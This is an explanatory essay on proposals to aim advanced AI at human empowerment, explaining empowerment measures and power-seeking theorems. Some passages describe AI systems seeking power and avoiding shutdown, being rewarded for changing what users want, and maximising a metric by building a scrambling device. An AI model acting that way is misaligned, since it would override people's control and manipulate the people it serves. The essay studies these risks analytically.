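# Aiming Advanced AI at Human Empowerment Instead of Detailed Human Values

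## What does it mean to aim an AI at human empowerment instead of human values?

Human empowerment is a proposed goal for advanced artificial intelligence. A person's empowerment is how much their possible actions can determine what happens later. Someone with savings, good health and legal rights has a lot of it, and a prisoner in solitary confinement has very little. Most work in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want, gives the system some account of what people value. Supporters of the empowerment goal think an AI can do without most of that account. It would instead work to keep people able to get what they want, whatever that turns out to be. The best-known statement of the idea is Jacob Cannell's 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, though researchers in robotics had been working towards it since 2005.

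Suppose a woman of thirty lets an AI manage her money, housing, medical care and contracts for the next fifty years. She wants to live in the village where she grew up, have no children, and give much of what she earns to the church there. An AI aimed at her values would model those wishes and act on them. It would buy the house, sign a binding pledge to the church and arrange her savings so that she can't easily divert them. An AI aimed at her empowerment would leave the wishes mostly alone and look after the things she could use for nearly any purpose, such as money she can reach, her health, her skills, her friendships and accurate information. If at forty-five she has lost her faith and wants to adopt a child abroad, the first AI will have spent fifteen years committing her to a life she no longer wants, while the second will have money and options ready for her. If she never changes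 her mind, the second AI will have served her less well, because the church went without its pledge and she rented when she wanted to own.

### Why values are hard to specify

The first AI uses value specification, which means someone gives it a description or learned model of what people value, and it acts on that. Such a description is hard to complete. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that relevant values tend to multiply without limit once people reflect on them, and that most are implicit, so people rely on them without knowing it. The woman would never think to tell her AI that she, not the estate agent, should tell her mother about the move. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) shows that even a single word, "harm", can be a problem. Lawyers still argue in individual cases over what counts as harm, so even a robot with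 a perfect command of English would have no settled rule to follow.

People also disagree sharply about what a correct answer from an AI would be, for example when a user's family is discussing euthanasia. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this example and concludes that no system can align equally with everyone's preferences. There may be a deeper problem within each person's own values. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values share no common scale. If Berlin was right, no consistent utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a score) can represent human values completely, because any weights it used would be made up. His view is open to serious doubt, and many people do trade such values off every day, but anyone who writes down the weights is assuming he was wrong.

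People's values also change. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), existing alignment techniques model a person's preferences with a single fixed reward function, which gives the score that training pushes the AI to maximise. If the person's preferences change, somebody has to decide whether to use the ones they had at thirty, the ones they had at forty-five, or some mixture. The paper also finds that common training practices may reward an AI for changing what its users want, or for keeping their wants the same so that they stay easy to satisfy.

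Those dangers are called value drift and lock-in. Value drift is a change in the values of a person, society or AI that they did not choose and might not endorse, as when ten years of an angry news feed make a patient man contemptuous of his neighbours. Lock-in is when some values or institutions persist for a very long time because nobody can revise them any longer, as with a machine-enforced constitution that has no amendment procedure. Many changes in values are not drift. For example, the woman's loss of faith would not be drift if it followed years of reading and argument and she is glad it happened.

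Most researchers respond to all this by skipping the list and having the AI learn from people's choices. In its survey of alignment papers, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) finds that most never define values, and that 82% use preferences in their place. In one well-known model, the assistance game, an AI tries to satisfy a person's preferences while uncertain what they are, and learns about them from the person's behaviour. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that observing behaviour and favouring simple explanations aren't enough to work out what an irrational person wants. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) explains this with three quantities: what the person wants, how well or badly the person's decisions serve those wants, and what the person does. Only the last can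 be observed, and it contains less information than the other two together. Say the woman lends her brother money three times and never gets it back. She may be generous and know what she is doing, or she may want the money returned and be a poor judge of her brother. In the extreme case, someone who always picks the best option by one set of values behaves exactly like someone who always picks the worst option by the reverse set. More data of the same kind won't separate them, so the AI needs an assumption, from somewhere else, about how people go wrong.

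In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that assistance games require that a true utility function exists and that the AI can identify it. Their own design drops that requirement, but the AI still needs a model of how people would behave given each goal they might have, and a working knowledge of how the world responds to actions. An empowerment goal therefore replaces one modelling task with another that its supporters expect to be easier.

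### From a robot's own options to somebody else's

Empowerment began as a proposal for how agents could look after themselves. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a general-purpose drive for animals and robots that a designer would not have to rebuild for every task. They summarized it as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Othello players try to keep many moves available, chimpanzees seek status, and people seek money, and in each case the reward is being able to do many different things later. They proposed to measure this ability as the amount of information an agent's actions can send to its own later sensor readings. An agent with a hundred possible actions that all produce the same perceived result has no empowerment, while one that can reliably bring about either of two states it can tell apart has more. The measure depends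 on what the agent could do, whether or not it ever does it.

Salge, Glackin and Polani warn in their survey *Empowerment* (2013) that an agent that maximises empowerment will not go to a state that someone outside wants it to reach if that state is not itself highly empowered.

Salge and Polani shifted the aim from an agent's own empowerment to someone else's. Their 2017 paper describes a robot that chooses actions to increase a human's empowerment. In one simulation, a laser beam blocks the person's way but cannot hurt the robot, and the person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam. Nobody tells the robot where the person is going or that lasers are bad. The robot is drawn to the beam only when the person is close enough to walk through. Salge and Polani offered this as a rough substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional first law, which says that a robot may not injure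 a human or let one come to harm. They did not claim to give a complete account of ethical behaviour, and they treated the drive as secondary to the robot's main job.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) based an assistant on human empowerment and tested it with real users steering a simulated lunar lander. The paper was a response to a practical problem with assistants that guess a person's goal. They can guess wrong, or the true goal may not be among the candidates they consider, and then their help gets in the way. The paper illustrates the alternative with a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, or it could clear a path and let the person walk. Clearing a path doesn't require the robot to decide where the person should end up.

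The argument that extra options help someone whose goals are unknown relies on a distinction between final and instrumental goals. A final goal is wanted for its own sake, as the woman may want her sister's company. An instrumental goal is wanted because it helps to achieve other goals, as she wants money in the bank. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar instrumental goals, such as gaining power. People who worry about AI usually cite it as bad news, since it suggests that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to take control. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, applied the same idea to helping others. If nearly everyone benefits from the same instrumental goals, a helper can serve a stranger by serving those, for example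 by opening a door. They trained agents to increase the number of future states that another agent could reach. They said that this gives the best chance of helping when nothing more is known about the other agent's preferences, but that it guarantees nothing in the worst case.

Research on this approach has continued. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes assistants trained to increase how much a person's actions affect the future, without inferring what the person wants. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) adds that helping one person can reduce a bystander's power, a problem hidden in settings with only one user. The newest version, from Heitzig and Potham, covers whole populations and measures each person's power by how many possible goals they could reliably reach.

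### Cannell's three claims

Cannell writes that he came up with the idea independently and found the work of Franzmeyer and colleagues afterwards. The earlier assistants opened doors in small simulated worlds. Cannell extended the idea to machines more capable than any human, planning over centuries for people who might by then be posthuman, with minds that run on computers and no longer depend on a body. He makes three claims in a few sentences, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

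Cannell argues that for long-run planning, the detailed differences between individuals' values become irrelevant, so an AI can simply optimise for people's empowerment. How far ahead the planning must look for this to hold depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each later step counts relative to the one before. With a factor of 0.95 a year, a benefit in year fifty counts for about 8% of the same benefit today; with 0.99 it counts for about 60%. In the comments under his essay, Cannell puts the claim more formally. As the factor approaches 1, the plan that maximises a person's power and the plan that maximises what they really value become nearly the same, for a wide class of values.

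Cannell uses empowerment to approximate only the long-term part of what people want. A commenter objected that people sometimes give up options on purpose, as when tourists board submarines or protesters have themselves tied to trees. Cannell agreed that a pure empowerment-maximiser would always choose long-term power over a short-term pleasure such as a hundred-dollar dinner. He answered that a learned model of people's values should cover the short-term part, which he expects to be much easier to model, and he gives this as the reason for the "almost" in his title. His proposal therefore includes some value specification, and the essay's unqualified claim that safe AI needs no detailed, accurate model of human values holds only if a rough model is good enough for the short term.

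The convergence claim therefore holds only if people are actually patient enough for their plans to agree, or if something justifies an AI acting as if they were. Their plans must also agree for long enough to cover what matters, since two people who both spend decades gaining power may still want to do opposite things with it. And the person's goal can't itself be a loss of power; Cannell accepts that the convergence fails for someone who wants to die.

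A human value diverges from empowerment if pursuing it reduces long-run power, or if power does not serve it. Cannell says the values that diverge most are also the least robust, the most likely to drift or change as people become posthuman and their culture changes faster. His main example is sex and reproduction, which he thinks would lose their purpose for minds that run on computers. Testing this claim would require a way to rank values by their distance from empowerment that does not already count stability, and then evidence that the distant ones do change more. The claim also depends on a particular forecast about posthumans, and a person who doubts the forecast has less reason to believe the claim holds for the next fifty years. Even if a value will probably change, an AI would need some additional reason to give it less weight today.

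Cannell infers from this instability that misstating the divergent values, or locking them in, could be disastrous. An AI that misstates the woman's wishes is wrong from the start, while one that locks them in may have described her perfectly at thirty and does harm only later, when she has changed and the AI has not. In the comments, he connects the two problems by arguing that values change over time, so any error in a model of them compounds.

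The danger claim holds only if an AI acts on its description of human values with enough power, and for long enough, that nobody corrects it in time. If the woman can edit the file every Sunday, a wrong entry is only a nuisance. The errors must also fall on values whose loss would be grave, which is slightly at odds with the idea that these are the values people are likeliest to leave behind anyway. Cannell claims only that the harm "could" happen. That is enough to justify a warning about specifying values, but to justify choosing empowerment instead, one would have to show that empowerment is less likely to go wrong, or would go wrong less badly. That comparison must include the ways an AI might mismeasure a person's power or refuse to let her use it.

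## How can a person's empowerment be measured?

Klyubin and colleagues based the original measure of empowerment on channel capacity, which engineers use to rate telephone lines and radio links. Applied to a person, empowerment is the most information, in bits, that her actions can send to later states. One bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose an observer sees only the outcome and tries to work out what the person did. If the observer can always tell, her actions determined the outcome, and if the observer can only guess, they made no difference.

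### How the calculation works

The calculation needs a table that gives the probability of every result after every action. The next step is to choose a way of acting, meaning a probability for each action, and work out its mutual information, which is how much the result reveals about the action on average. Each pair of an action and a result contributes

log₂ (probability of the result after that action ÷ probability of the result overall)

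and the mutual information is the average of these values, weighted by how often each pair occurs. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any way of acting can produce.

Suppose a woman stands in a hallway with four doors, each leading to a different room. If she chooses each door equally often, every room has an overall probability of 1/4, and a probability of 1 once she picks its door. The logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities is log₂ 4 = 2 for every room, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If she goes to the kitchen 97% of the time and to each other room 1% of the time, the mutual information is 0.24 bits. Her empowerment is 2 bits in both cases, because it is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing could give, and here that comes from choosing evenly. With eight rooms her empowerment would be 3 bits, and each further doubling of the number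 of rooms would add one bit.

When actions are reliable, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different results a person can bring about. Klyubin and colleagues calculated this for an agent on an endless grid that can step to a neighbouring cell or stay put. After five steps it can be in any of 61 cells, which is 5.93 bits. In a maze of 100 cells, ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and tended to be higher in cells with a shorter average walk to the rest of the maze. Someone has to choose how many steps to look ahead. With only one step, scores in the same maze ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits and reflected little more than how many walls surrounded each cell. A dead agent scores zero because every action would have the same result.

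Actions add less to empowerment when their results are unreliable. Suppose the woman has one button for the heating and one for the lights, and each does the other's job 10% of the time. If she presses both equally often, the right result contributes log₂ (0.9 ÷ 0.5), about 0.85, and the wrong one log₂ (0.1 ÷ 0.5), about −2.32. Weighting these by 90% and 10% gives a capacity of about 0.53 bits. If the buttons misfire half the time, she has no control and the capacity is zero. If they misfire every time, it rises to a full bit, because an observer can tell from the result which button she pressed. That score makes sense if she knows the buttons are swapped, but otherwise she will turn on the lights when she wants heat.

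### From what a person senses to what happens

Klyubin and colleagues measured results at the agent's own sensors, which oddly leaves out any effect the agent can't sense. In one test, they put a pushable box on the agent's grid. When the agent's sensors registered the box, its five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79 near the box, because it could also choose where the box ended up. Without that sensor input, the score stayed at 5.93 everywhere, although the agent could push the box just as well. By this measure, a woman whose donation builds a school abroad has no power over whether the school exists unless news of it reaches her.

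Measuring a person's empowerment at her senses can also overstate her power. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell gives the example of an echo command, which prints back whatever a user types. Typing ten random letters sends about 47 bits from the user's fingers to her eyes but changes nothing else in the world. A mirror does much the same for gestures. An AI that measured empowerment this way could therefore score very well by giving a person a headset that responds vividly to her every movement.

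Cannell proposes measuring how actions affect the state of the world, as represented in the AI's own model, so that what the woman sees in the headset is only a small part of the total. He notes that later researchers often do this. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, 2026) still uses the older definition, in which empowerment is the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its later observations. For an AI that serves people, the state of the world is the better target. But it adds a new difficulty, because the world can differ in endless ways that nobody cares about. If she stirs her coffee clockwise rather than anticlockwise, she briefly changes the state of the world, and with a sufficiently detailed model the measure would include that choice among her powers.

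### Actions a person could never find

Channel capacity also assumes that a person could produce any sequence of actions. As Cannell points out, some reasonably short string of keystrokes, typed into a computer today, would give a person control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but nobody could find it by guessing. The formula still treats that fortune as being as available to a person as the money in their bank account, because a short string of keystrokes would give them access to either.

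He suggests counting only the states that a person could realistically reach, and modelling her as a physical being with limited computing power. He doesn't think the problem matters much for safety, because any powerful AI would have to solve it to plan for itself. This argument is weak because an AI that overrates its own abilities will fail at things and can learn from the failures, but one that overrates a person's abilities may go on believing that it has empowered her until somebody checks what she can actually do.

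A commenter on Cannell's essay raised a more damaging objection. An AI could force a person to sit in front of a box that encrypts whatever she does and uses the output to decide the fate of the universe. Each input produces a different future, so her channel capacity is as high as it can be. But she doesn't know which input leads to which future, so she can do no better than choosing at random.

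Suppose the box has ten on-off switches, and each of the 1,024 possible settings produces a different outcome. The capacity is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, whether or not each setting has a label telling her exactly what it does. The number of ways to match settings to outcomes is 2,640 digits long, and all of them get the same score, though she could use very few of them. Cannell's remedy for the cryptocurrency case doesn't help here, because she can easily produce all 1,024 settings and could realistically reach any of the outcomes by flipping switches at random.

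The commenter added that the box may score higher than an AI that served her well, because people often want limits on their own power. She may want other people to have some of that power, or want to be sure she can't destroy the sun with a typo. But an AI that maximises channel capacity has a reason to make as much as possible depend on each of her keystrokes.

Plain channel capacity is therefore a bad goal for a powerful AI. Assistants that open doors in small simulated worlds cannot build a scrambling box, so their good behaviour is not evidence that a more capable system would avoid building one.

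### Counting the goals a person could reach

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes counting the possible goals a person could reach, with more credit for those she could reach reliably. In a fuller derivation published in 2026, Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity has no clear connection to attaining goals.

In this measure, a goal is any condition that the world might meet, such as the woman living in her home village. For each goal, the AI calculates her capability, C. If the goal already holds, C is 1. If events have ended and she never reached it, C is 0. Otherwise, C is the average C of the states that might come next, multiplied by her discount factor. To take that average, the AI predicts what she would do if she had this goal, what other people would do, and what it would do itself. C is the probability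 that she reaches the goal, discounted for delay. For example, if she is certain to reach a goal in three steps and her discount factor is 0.9, C is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

Her individual power, I, combines the capabilities for all the possible goals:

I = log₂ (sum of C^ζ over all possible goals)

The exponent ζ (zeta) is a number above 1 that sets how much reliability matters. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, the woman in the hallway has a C of 1 for each of the four rooms, so I is log₂ 4, the same 2 bits as before. With the faulty buttons, C is 0.9 for heating and 0.9 for light, so I is log₂ (0.81 + 0.81), or about 0.70 bits. The channel capacity for the same buttons was 0.53 bits. The two measures therefore agree when actions are reliable but can differ when there is noise.

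To see what the exponent ζ does, suppose she can choose which of two coins to toss, and each coin decides between two different prizes. She can give herself at most a 50% chance of any one of the four prizes. If ζ were 1, these four chances of 1/2 would add up to 2, giving her 1 bit, the same as if she could choose between two certain prizes. With ζ = 2, each chance is squared to 1/4, so they add up to 1 and she has 0 bits.

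The scrambling box now scores very badly. Whichever of the 1,024 outcomes she wants, her chance of getting it is 1 in 1,024. Squaring that chance and summing over all 1,024 outcomes gives 1/1,024, so I is −10 bits, whereas channel capacity was +10. Negative power in this measure means that chance decides nearly everything. If the goal list includes the present state of the world, that goal is already met and adds 1 to the sum, which raises I to roughly zero. A labelled box scores about 10 bits with or without that goal.

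But the box scores below 10 bits only because the AI's model of the woman includes her ignorance. If the AI assumed that she knew what every setting did, C would be 1 for every outcome and the box would score 10 bits again. Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that for a perfectly rational person in a one-step choice, with ζ = 1 and a separate goal for each outcome, I is at least as high as channel capacity.

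The AI in the 2025 design also assumes that a person expects the worst of any action the AI hasn't ruled out, and plans accordingly. Heitzig and Potham don't claim that people really think this way. They chose the assumption because it gives the AI a reason to label its buttons properly and promise to respond to commands in fixed ways. Doing so increases the person's power, and the AI doesn't have to guess what she wants.

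### Why the formula has this form

The 2026 paper derives the formula for I from seven conditions. Four of them concern how power depends on a person's goals. Power should depend only on how many goals she can reach and how well, not on which goals they are, and it should rise when any capability rises. A goal she can reach equally well in two situations shouldn't affect which situation gives her more power, and a goal she can't reach at all shouldn't count. Any measure that meets these four conditions must add up some function of C over the goals.

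Two more conditions imply that this function is C raised to an exponent above 1. First, power must go up when some capability moves from a goal she is less likely to reach to one she is more likely to reach. Second, if a delay reduces all her capabilities by the same factor, the ranking of situations must stay the same. The last condition is that if her life divides into two areas that don't affect each other, such as her garden and her chess, her total power must be the sum of her power in each. This requires the logarithm. Heitzig and Potham called their choice of logarithm "somewhat arbitrary" in 2025, so the later derivation is an improvement. The formula for C is less well justified, because their conditions only narrow it to a family of formulas. They took the simplest, which they call a pragmatic choice.

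The derivation depends on its conditions, and one of them, the preference for reliability, is open to doubt. Suppose that in one town the woman would have a 50% chance of succeeding as a nurse and a 50% chance as a carpenter, while in another the chances are 90% and 10%. With ζ = 2, the first town gives her −1 bits and the second about −0.29, so an AI would favor the second. But if she is equally likely to want either career, her overall chance of getting the one she wants is 50% in both towns. The formula ranks the second town higher only because it is required to value reliability more than an even spread of chances.

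The conditions also allow any ζ above 1. Heitzig and Potham argue for 2 by symmetry. Someone who can choose freely among k outcomes scores log₂ k bits. If chance picks evenly among them whatever she does, her score should in their view be −log₂ k, which is true only when ζ is 2. This argument gives no practical reason to think that 2 strikes the right balance for real people.

### When more options stop helping

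If every option works reliably, channel capacity rises with each one an AI adds, however many there are. Heitzig and Potham prove that for someone who makes mistakes, goal-attainment power instead peaks at a limited number of options. In their model, the person is more likely to pick the option she wants than any other, but each extra option makes a mistake more likely. Her chance of picking correctly from k options is e^β ÷ (e^β + k − 1), where β expresses how accurately she chooses. Her power is highest with about (e^β − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1) options.

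Someone who picks correctly 95% of the time from two options has an e^β of 19. With ζ = 2, her best menu has 18 options:

| Options | Channel capacity | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 bits | 95% | 0.85 bits |
| 18 | 4.2 bits | 53% | 2.33 bits |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 16% | 1.37 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 2% | −1.52 bits |

This proof concerns a simple model of choice and isn't evidence about how people use menus. The model ignores how well the options are organised, though a library with a catalogue can be easier to use than a small heap of books. Even with the best menu, she chooses wrongly almost half the time, which few people would call empowering. With ζ = 3, the best menu would have only nine options and she would choose correctly about 70% of the time. So the value of ζ that Heitzig and Potham picked for its symmetry also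 determines how many mistakes an AI should accept in return for more variety.

Human mistakes also give the AI a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives one of two commands, gets it wrong 10% of the time and is equally likely to err when confirming, and the discount factor is 0.99 per step. If the AI obeys at once, her C for each goal is about 0.89. If it checks with her once, C rises to about 0.96. Checking twice would lower C slightly, because of the added delay and the risk that she gets a confirmation wrong. According to Heitzig and Potham, a robot that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to ask, since it would not account for human error.

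### What the measure still needs

Both measures need a world model that predicts what follows from each action, and long plans require a very large number of predictions. An agent with five possible actions at each step has almost ten million possible sequences after ten steps, which is one reason trained assistants rely on approximations. An AI that serves more than one person also needs a rule for combining their scores. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some aspects of power even when its inputs are right, so they would have the AI favour high-scoring actions without always taking the top one.

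Measuring goal-attainment power also requires a list of possible goals, and the choice of goals can greatly change the result. Heitzig and Potham warn that some goals come in many more variations than others. Suppose the list has one entry for living in the home village and 500 for owning particular models of car. A woman who could reach all of them has about 8.97 bits of power. Losing the village would lower that by only 0.003 bits, so an AI using that list would give almost no weight to whether she could ever go home.

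One way around the problem is to drop the separate list and treat every possible state of the world as a goal. The 2026 paper offers this as an alternative, but in 2025 the same authors had rejected a similar approach, partly because the scores would change in undesirable ways when someone refined the world model. A model that distinguished 500 cars and only one village would bring back the same distortion. Another option, which they describe as a middle ground with assistance games, is to weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it. That could correct for the cars, but the weights would describe what people want, and an empowerment goal was meant to avoid the need for most of that information.

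The 2025 paper models how a person would act for each goal she might have. In the model, she acts partly from habit and partly by imperfect calculation, with assumptions about what she expects of others. Learning those details from behaviour is difficult for the same reason as in the example of the woman who kept lending money to her brother.

Errors in this model can lead the AI to offer a person too many options or too few. Suppose the AI believes that she picks correctly from two options 95% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. It will offer her 18 options and estimate her power at 2.33 bits, when she actually has about −0.61 bits and would have done best with three options. If the AI instead believes the figure is 80% when it is really 95%, it will offer her only three options when she could have used 18.

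## Do plans for different long-run goals converge on gaining power?

Cannell expects an AI's mistakes about what a person wants to matter less the further ahead the AI plans. If nearly all long-run goals require the same early steps, the AI can take those steps for her without knowing which goal she has.

This argument conflates three claims: that most goals favour gaining power early, that one measure of power can stand in for any goal, and that power is enough for a good outcome. People who warn about power-seeking AI need only the first. Cannell needs a measure of power that can stand in for the goals of whoever the AI serves, and power must also be enough for that person's life to go well.

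### From an informal idea to a theorem

Stephen Omohundro proposed an early version of instrumental convergence for AI in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom gave it a definition in 2012 that later authors still quote. Bostrom calls an instrumental goal convergent if achieving it would make an agent's final goal more likely to be realized, for a wide range of final goals and situations. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists the usual candidates, most of which are forms of power: staying alive, keeping one's final goals unchanged, and gaining resources, information and intelligence.

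*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this idea mathematically. It models the world as a set of states and actions, with fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A goal is a reward function that assigns a number to every state. The agent always knows which state it is in and follows the best possible plan for its goal.

They then define a quantity called POWER, which is how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many goals. With γ (gamma) as the discount factor,

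POWER = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average over goals of (best achievable total from this state − value of this state)

The subtraction removes the value of the agent's current state, and the fraction turns a total over all future steps into an average per step. If each state's value is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck forever in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose among three permanent states has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

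Turner and colleagues use "most goals" in a technical sense. They take any one goal, shuffle its values among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled goals favour each action. Most goals favour an action if, whichever goal they start from, at least as many of the shuffled goals favour it as favour the alternative. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting with Pac-Man. The player can die at once or survive to eat either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. Two of them make death the best ending and four make it one of the fruits, so most goals favour staying alive.

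Turner and colleagues prove two main results. The first holds for any discount factor γ, but it requires one branch of the future to contain an exact copy of the other, with the same timing, and few environments are that regular. The second does not require the timing to match, but it holds only when γ is exactly 1, where the agent cares about its average reward over an endless future and ignores anything temporary. Most goals then lead the agent towards the branch with more permanent endings and away from any single ending, including shutdown.

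### A fork with three endings

A small example shows how much patience matters. One path leads in one step to a single end state, and another leads in two steps to a choice among three. Only end states have value, and each one's value is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

The path with the choice is better if γ times the highest of its three values exceeds the value of the single ending. The chance that a random number between 0 and 1 falls below a threshold equals the threshold, so the share of goals that favour the choice is the average of γ times the highest value. The highest of three random values is 3/4 on average, which makes the share 0.75γ. With 99 endings instead of three, the share would be 0.99γ.

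| Discount factor | Share favouring a choice of 3 | Share favouring a choice of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 49.5% |
| 0.9 | 67.5% | 89.1% |
| 0.99 | 74.3% | 98.0% |
| Limit of 1 | 75% | 99% |

Plans converge more when the planner is more patient and when the wider path offers more choices. But for a quarter of goals, the narrow path is still better than a choice of three, however patient the planner is, because it leads to the best ending for those goals. If the woman most wants a life in her home village, and only the narrow path leads there, she will still take it when she is more patient.

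In the limit, the 75% doesn't depend on the values being evenly spread. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to the four endings, and the highest value falls on the narrow path in six of them. Below the limit, the spread matters a lot. With a discount factor of 0.9, someone who values the four endings at 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 will take the short path in all 24 cases, because waiting would lose her more value than she could gain by choosing a better ending.

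The path with the choice also offers more POWER at every discount factor (3/4 against 1/2), including 0.5, where most goals favour the other path. So the best plan is not by definition the one that gains power. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one road leads to three end states and another leads more directly to two of the same three. The road with more POWER is better for only a third of goals, even as the discount factor approaches 1. This failure is mild, because a patient agent that takes the longer road still reaches the end state it wants.

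Real people may be unable to reach the limit. Cannell accepts that death restricts how patient a person can sensibly be, and he expects posthumans to be more patient because they might never die. A person who cares about every future year equally, but has a 2% chance of dying in each, should plan with a discount factor of about 0.98 a year. If the wider choice takes her 20 years longer to reach, the share of goals that favour it is 0.75 × 0.98²⁰, or about 50%.

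### What the theorems leave out

Turner and colleagues warn that most real tasks hide part of the world from the agent and that trained systems rarely act optimally. Turner and Tadepalli partly addressed these problems by replacing optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changes to its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If those changes can turn each setting that leads to outcome A into n settings that lead to a set of outcomes B, with no overlap, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. For three endings against one, that gives three to one, or 75% again. An agent that chooses at random also meets the condition, but one that always presses the same button doesn't.

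These results count possible goals and settings without measuring how common each one is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions rather than choosing them at random. People's goals aren't random either, whereas a random shuffle might give a patch of gravel the value that a mother places on her child's life. The share of real people who would benefit from taking the wider path could well be above 75%, since so many of them want health and money, but showing that would require evidence about people.

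Turner and colleagues also conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their theorem about larger sets of endings applies at a discount factor of exactly 1. They show that an action that gains POWER at 1 also gains it at factors close enough to 1, but they leave to future work how the share of goals that favour an action at 1 relates to the share just below 1.

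These theorems are also not about channel capacity. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which channel capacity depends on whether the number of steps ahead is odd or even, so it never settles on a long-run value. In another comparison, two situations have the same capacity although only one lets the agent choose an early reward and a later one independently. POWER handles these cases better, but it assumes the agent acts optimally, so, like channel capacity, it counts plans that people could never find.

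### Can one measure stand in for any goal?

The limit claim that Cannell makes in his comments is much stronger than these theorems. If V is what a person really values about the world at each step and P is a measure of her power, then as γ approaches 1,

best plan for the discounted sum of P ≈ best plan for the discounted sum of V

for a wide class of values, which he thinks includes or overlaps the human range. He attributes this to "convergence to empowerment theorems" but gives no proof, and the theorems of Turner and his co-authors don't imply it. They count how many goals favour one branch over another, which is different from finding one function whose best plan matches the best plan for each goal.

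The fork is a counterexample to any version of the claim that covers all goals. Any P must rank one path above the other or rank them equally, but even in the limit, some goals favour one path and some favour the other. Cannell can exclude the goals that favour the narrow path from his wide class, but then the AI needs to know whether the goals of the person it serves are in that class. P also doesn't help choose the last step, because each of the three endings has a POWER of 1/2. A planner with no other criterion would have to pick one at random.

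A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. Even if the plans differ, following the one for power might give a person most of what she could have had. In the limit, someone who could pick the best of all four endings would get 0.8 on average. If the AI takes her down the path with the choice and she picks the ending, she gets 0.75, or 94% of that. If the AI picks an ending at random, she gets 0.5, no better than on the narrow path. The early steps are therefore worth taking only if somebody who knows the goal makes the final choice, which is a good reason to give the power to her rather than to the AI.

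The 94% depends on how her values are spread across the four endings. If only one ending is worth anything to her, the path with the choice gives her full value three times in four and nothing otherwise, an average of 75%. If she would be happy with any ending but one, she loses nothing by taking that path.

Tarsney proves a general result about this difference. He considers agents that choose between situations, each offering a menu of lotteries over final outcomes, and whose goals are random without favouring any outcome. If one menu includes everything on another plus more, such an agent is more likely to choose the larger menu. The result would apply to the fork if the wide path kept the narrow path's ending as a fourth choice, and in that limiting case no goal would favour the narrow path. Money that can still buy the village house is power of this kind, and so is free information, since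 anyone can ignore it and act as she would have without it. But Tarsney concedes that most real choices rule out something the alternative would have left open.

For those choices, he proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with random goals are more likely to choose. His proof compares two kinds of control. In a housing lottery with four villages, for example, a person with a veto can rule out one village and has a 1/3 chance of getting each of the others. A person with a boost can raise her chance of getting one village to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance for each of the rest.

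Someone who would be happy in every village but one should take the veto, which guarantees that she will be happy. The boost would leave a 1/6 chance of ending up in the village she dislikes. Someone who would be happy in only one village should take the boost, because it gives her a 1/2 chance of living there, compared with 1/3 under the veto. Which kind of control is more powerful therefore depends on how many of the villages she would be happy in.

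The measures of empowerment also rank the options in this case differently. Channel capacity is higher with the veto, at 0.42 bits against 0.21. Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment power, with ζ = 2 and one goal for living in each village, is higher with the boost, at 0 bits against −1.17. Adding four more goals, each for living anywhere but a particular village, puts the veto ahead by 2.15 bits to 1.92. Whoever chooses the measure or the list of goals is therefore guessing what people are like. The AI needs to ask this woman only one question to find out whether she is easy to please, which is far less than it would need for a full account of her values.

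Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more when an agent has a real chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that cares only about outcomes could do no better, and being close to absolute power is nearly as good. Convergence may predict little in a crowded world where even the most powerful have rivals and where pursuing power can mean giving up a quiet private life. Cannell's claim is therefore more plausible for his far-future posthumans than for a woman planning her next fifty years.

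### Power that is useful by definition

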